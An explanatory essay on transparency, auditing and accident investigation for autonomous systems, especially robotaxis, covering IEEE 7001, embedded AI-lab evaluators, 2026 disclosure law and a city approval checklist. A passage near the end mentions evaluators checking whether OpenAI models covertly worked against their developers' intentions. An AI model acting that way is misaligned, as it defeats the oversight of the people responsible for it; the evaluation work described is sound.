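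A reviewer should start with what could hurt people rather than with how reliable each part is. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For the 2016 Tesla crash, it suggests either making the vision system able to detect a truck crossing the road or allowing the system to be used only where missing such a truck can't cause a crash. The second remedy would work even if nobody understood the vision system.

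Falco and colleagues would have independent auditors do the review, as in accounting. Each company would be checked against rules with yes-or-no answers, and its trade secrets would be shown to the auditors instead of the public. Falco and colleagues acknowledge that accounting has had frauds such as Enron. A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed limit on how often a network may miss a cyclist, whereas accountants broadly agree on how to calculate a profit. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that writing audit standards alone can do harm, because they multiply, contradict each other and are ignored. It proposes a standing board that would revise audit methods as the technology changes.

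Public registers reach more people than other remedies, but they usually contain the least information. A robotaxi register could list the operator, the number of cars, where and in what conditions they drive, the current software version and a phone number to call when a car blocks the street. A neighbour would then know whom to ask and would notice if the company quietly extended its service to icy nights, but she still couldn't judge whether the extension was wise.

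### Investigators after an accident

Falco and colleagues stress that, besides downloading a recorder's data, investigators have to interview witnesses, examine physical evidence and interpret it all together. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed this with volunteers in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Some volunteers acted out an accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered or sprung frame that a person wears. Others interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then compared their testimony with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it in future. A rehearsal like this can test the procedure, but it can't show whether a company with a lot to lose would cooperate.

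In his essay on air accident investigators, Macrae explains that they get better answers than people looking for a culprit because they study the whole system, do not assign blame, and involve everyone concerned while keeping control of their own findings. An employee who expects the investigation to lead to lessons rather than a prosecution has more reason to admit that nobody was watching the recordings. The public can then read facts that would otherwise have stayed inside the company, as it could after the Tempe crash.

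Investigation comes too late to help the victim, though, and its lessons may take years to have any effect. Macrae notes that Uber responded to the Tempe findings by promising a safety management system for its test cars within five years. By his reckoning, Volvo expected self-driving cars to be in large-scale use in about the same time.

### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In 2026, developers of general-purpose AI models began to try another remedy, embedding outside evaluators in the company. Like ordinary evaluators, they test a model and report how it behaved, but they can also read training records and question staff. They may therefore uncover deployment decisions as well as faults in the model.

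Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic plans to give its evaluators access comparable to an employee's. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House document. The document includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

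Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems a reasonable minimum.

The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to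 approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said, publicly or to CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

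On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

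The rule about conversations could matter a great deal, because employees often know things that nobody has written down. Journalists heard about deadlines and near misses from Uber's staff. Under similar terms, an evaluator who heard the same things would have needed a log, a document or Uber's agreement before publishing any of it. If Uber had refused to confirm something, readers would at least have known about the refusal.

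A robotaxi company could admit evaluators on the same terms. An evaluator with access to the remote assistance logs could probably calculate within days how often the cars need help, a figure that all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey.

### Grading a robotaxi

IEEE 7001-2021 is an international engineering standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is to different people. It grew partly out of Winfield's argument in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. Nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. The standard instead sets separate levels of transparency for five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

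In the 2021 draft that Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe, each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. An assessor checks whether the system has the property that defines each level. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 requires an interactive version of it. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if…?". The levels for users are independent, so a designer can provide level 3 without level 2. For investigators, each level includes the one below.

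Suppose a robotaxi's app has a guide to how the car behaves and a button that gives a reason for its last manoeuvre. Signs on the doors say that it is driverless and explain what its cameras record. The company has given certifiers a description of the car and how it was tested. The recorder stores sensor data, commands and high-level decisions in the company's own format. Lawyers can obtain evidence of certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment. On the draft scales, the car would get roughly these grades:

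| Audience | Level | What earns it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 1 and 3 | The guide and the "why" button | Answers to "what would you do if…?" |
| Public | 2 | Signs and information about recording | Crash rates, known faults and remote staffing |
| Certifiers | 2 | A description of the car and its testing | A simulation they can examine |
| Investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of inputs and commands | A standard log format |
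| Lawyers | 2 | Quality and risk assessments | Evidence of ethical governance |

The recorder stays at level 2 although it logs decisions, because level 3 also requires an established format. The format matters because an investigator with a proprietary log needs the company's help to read it. Level 4 would add the reasons for the decisions, and level 5 would add tools for visualising the log.

The public's grade of 2 is more worrying, because neither of the levels behind it covers how often such cars hit people. A cyclist may know at once that the car is driverless and has cameras, yet have no idea of that risk. The riders' level 3 also deserves some suspicion, because the explanation they get by pressing a button can be plausible but unrelated to why the car made the manoeuvre. The draft defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, so an assessor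 should test whether the explanations are true.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a company could advertise compliance after providing only a manual. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading. OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021* adds that the standard doesn't tell designers how to reach a level. The standard is most useful to a buyer or regulator who first decides which level each audience needs.

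### The law in December 2026

Legal duties to disclose also differ by audience, and several have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Regulators | Postponed for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act: instructions for use | Deployers, the organisations that use a system | Postponed for high-risk systems |
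| EU AI Act: explanation of a decision | The person affected | Tied to the high-risk categories |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Regulators, accident inspectors and, through a register, the public | Passed, but the full scheme is not yet in operation |
| California: traffic violations by driverless cars | The DMV | In effect since July 2026 |
| California: frontier AI law (SB 53) | The public and state emergency officials | In effect since January 2026 |
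| New York: frontier AI law (RAISE Act) | State officials | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by amending the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. According to The National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

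Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars. The AI Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules, and the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The right to an explanation wouldn't help an injured cyclist either. It covers certain decisions, such as a refusal of credit, that an organisation makes about a person using a listed high-risk system. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It can often do this without understanding the network, so the right mainly reduces social opacity. Because the right depends on the high-risk categories, it will presumably have little effect before December 2027.

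The British act suits robotaxis much better. It makes a named company answerable for how an authorised car drives, and makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require. Inspectors will be able to investigate accidents without assigning blame. The act also restricts marketing that could mislead people about whether a car can drive itself. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The government says it expects the full scheme to be running in the second half of 2027.

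In the United States, the federal order on crash reports still doesn't cover violations that injure nobody. California has partly filled this gap by letting police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV. California's frontier AI law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. California's law doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor, but they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

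### Explanation instead of disclosure, and the reverse

A company can truthfully explain what its software did and still leave out the design decision that mattered. After the 2016 Florida crash, Tesla's first news release, quoted in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. This makes the crash sound like bad luck with the light. The system was never designed to identify a crossing truck, and a better account of how the camera processed a white trailer would not have revealed that.

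Someone who receives such an explanation should ask what a person could have decided differently. If the company responds with more detail about pixels, it has probably misunderstood the question or hopes the questioner won't notice that it hasn't answered.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a company discloses a component that nobody can understand. If a regulator receives all of a vision network's weights, neither the regulator nor the company can interpret them. The working group behind IEEE 7001 asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part but not understand its behaviour. Winfield and colleagues list this question among the unresolved difficulties of drafting the standard.

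Embedded evaluators may encounter both kinds of question in the same assessment. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have covertly worked against their developers' intentions during internal use. Logs could reveal many such cases. Apollo will also examine the claim that training did not give the models an incentive to do this. Training records can show what the developers rewarded, but not everything the models learned from those rewards. Alex Mallen of the research organisation Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings of the test. More access helps evaluators design better tests, but they would still lack methods that nobody has developed yet.

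### Does seeing a system help anyone control it?

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency, questioning the belief that people who can see a system can understand it and hold it to account. Disclosure does little if those who see the facts have no power to act on them. A company can bury an important document among thousands of unimportant ones. The information may also be out of date after the next software release, and the burden of checking it may fall on individuals without the time or training. Ananny and Crawford want people to look at how a system's machinery, staff and institutions affect one another, and not only at what is inside it.

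Robotaxis provide some evidence for their view. San Francisco firefighters' complaints were public for about three years before Texas tightened its rules, so making the problems visible was clearly not enough.

But disclosure can work quickly when the right people receive a specific fact. Once the DMV learned about the dragging, it could act because it had the power to suspend Cruise's permits. In a 2017 essay, Winfield similarly writes that public trust requires accountability as well as transparency. Ananny and Crawford don't recommend secrecy, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their criticism applies most to a company that publishes a great deal for no particular audience, and much less to a regulator who demands the number of remote interventions and can refuse a permit without it.

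### A city considers a robotaxi fleet

Suppose a company asks a northern city to allow 200 driverless robotaxis from 1 November. Many American states reserve such decisions for state agencies, so the city may have to ask its questions through them or attach conditions to something it controls, such as pick-up bays at the airport. The order of the questions matters because the city can't judge the company's record until it knows where and when the cars will drive.

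| Question | Evidence to demand | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where, when and in what weather will the cars drive? | A map, hours, measurable weather limits and what the car does when it reaches one | "Wherever the software is confident" |
| 2. Who accepted the remaining risk, and why? | The safety case, the approving manager's name and a list of unfixed faults | Nobody in particular, or "there are no known faults" |
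| 3. How have the cars done in conditions like ours? | Miles, crashes and near misses by software version, light and weather | The company withholds its mileage or has never estimated how often the cars miss cyclists |
| 4. What protects people when the network is wrong? | Track tests run by outsiders, including one with a person lying beside the car | The car may move after hitting someone before anybody has found out where the person is |
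| 5. How much do the cars depend on remote staff? | Requests per 1,000 miles, the share that changed the car's plan, and the longest waits | The figures are secret even from the city |
| 6. Who reviewed the safety case? | The reviewer's contract, other business with the company, and a list of what they couldn't check | The reviewer needs the company's permission to tell the city about a danger |
| 7. What will the recorder keep, and who can have it? | A specification, a storage period and a signed access agreement | The company will decide after each accident |
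| 8. What happens when the software changes? | Notice of each release, repeated test results and agreed grounds for suspension | The city can't get the service paused after a bad release |

The company's answer to the first question is "all streets, at all hours, in suitable weather". The city should send this back and ask who decides what weather is suitable. A usable limit might be that the cars stop taking passengers when snow hides the lane markings, provided the company can show that the cars detect this reliably.

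On the third question, the company has an excellent record over 20 million driverless miles, but none of them were in snow, which is reason enough to refuse a driverless winter service. The city could invite the company to test with safety drivers over the winter and start the driverless service in spring. Even a good first driverless winter would prove little about injuries. If human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, the rate the IIHS used for San Francisco, 200 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have to go almost four months without an injury crash, possibly longer than the snow lasts, to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse.

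Five remote workers for 200 cars looks generous on an ordinary day, but if a power cut makes every car ask for help at once and each request takes a minute, the last car will wait 40 minutes. The company could employ more staff or program the cars to clear the road without advice. The city should also ask what the workers can see and whether they know how the car will use their answers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, information about its current state, and a model of how it works. A remote worker who sees only a narrow camera view of a bus lacks the information about the current state, however quickly she replies.

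Finally, the company says it can't explain why its network misses some cyclists. The city shouldn't refuse for that alone, because no competitor could explain its own network's misses either. It should ask how many cyclists the network misses, in what light, and what else would stop the car. If the company has measured the misses and its separate braking monitor caught nearly all of them in independent tests, the city can weigh that evidence. If the company answers that neural networks are black boxes and nobody can know, the city should turn it down.
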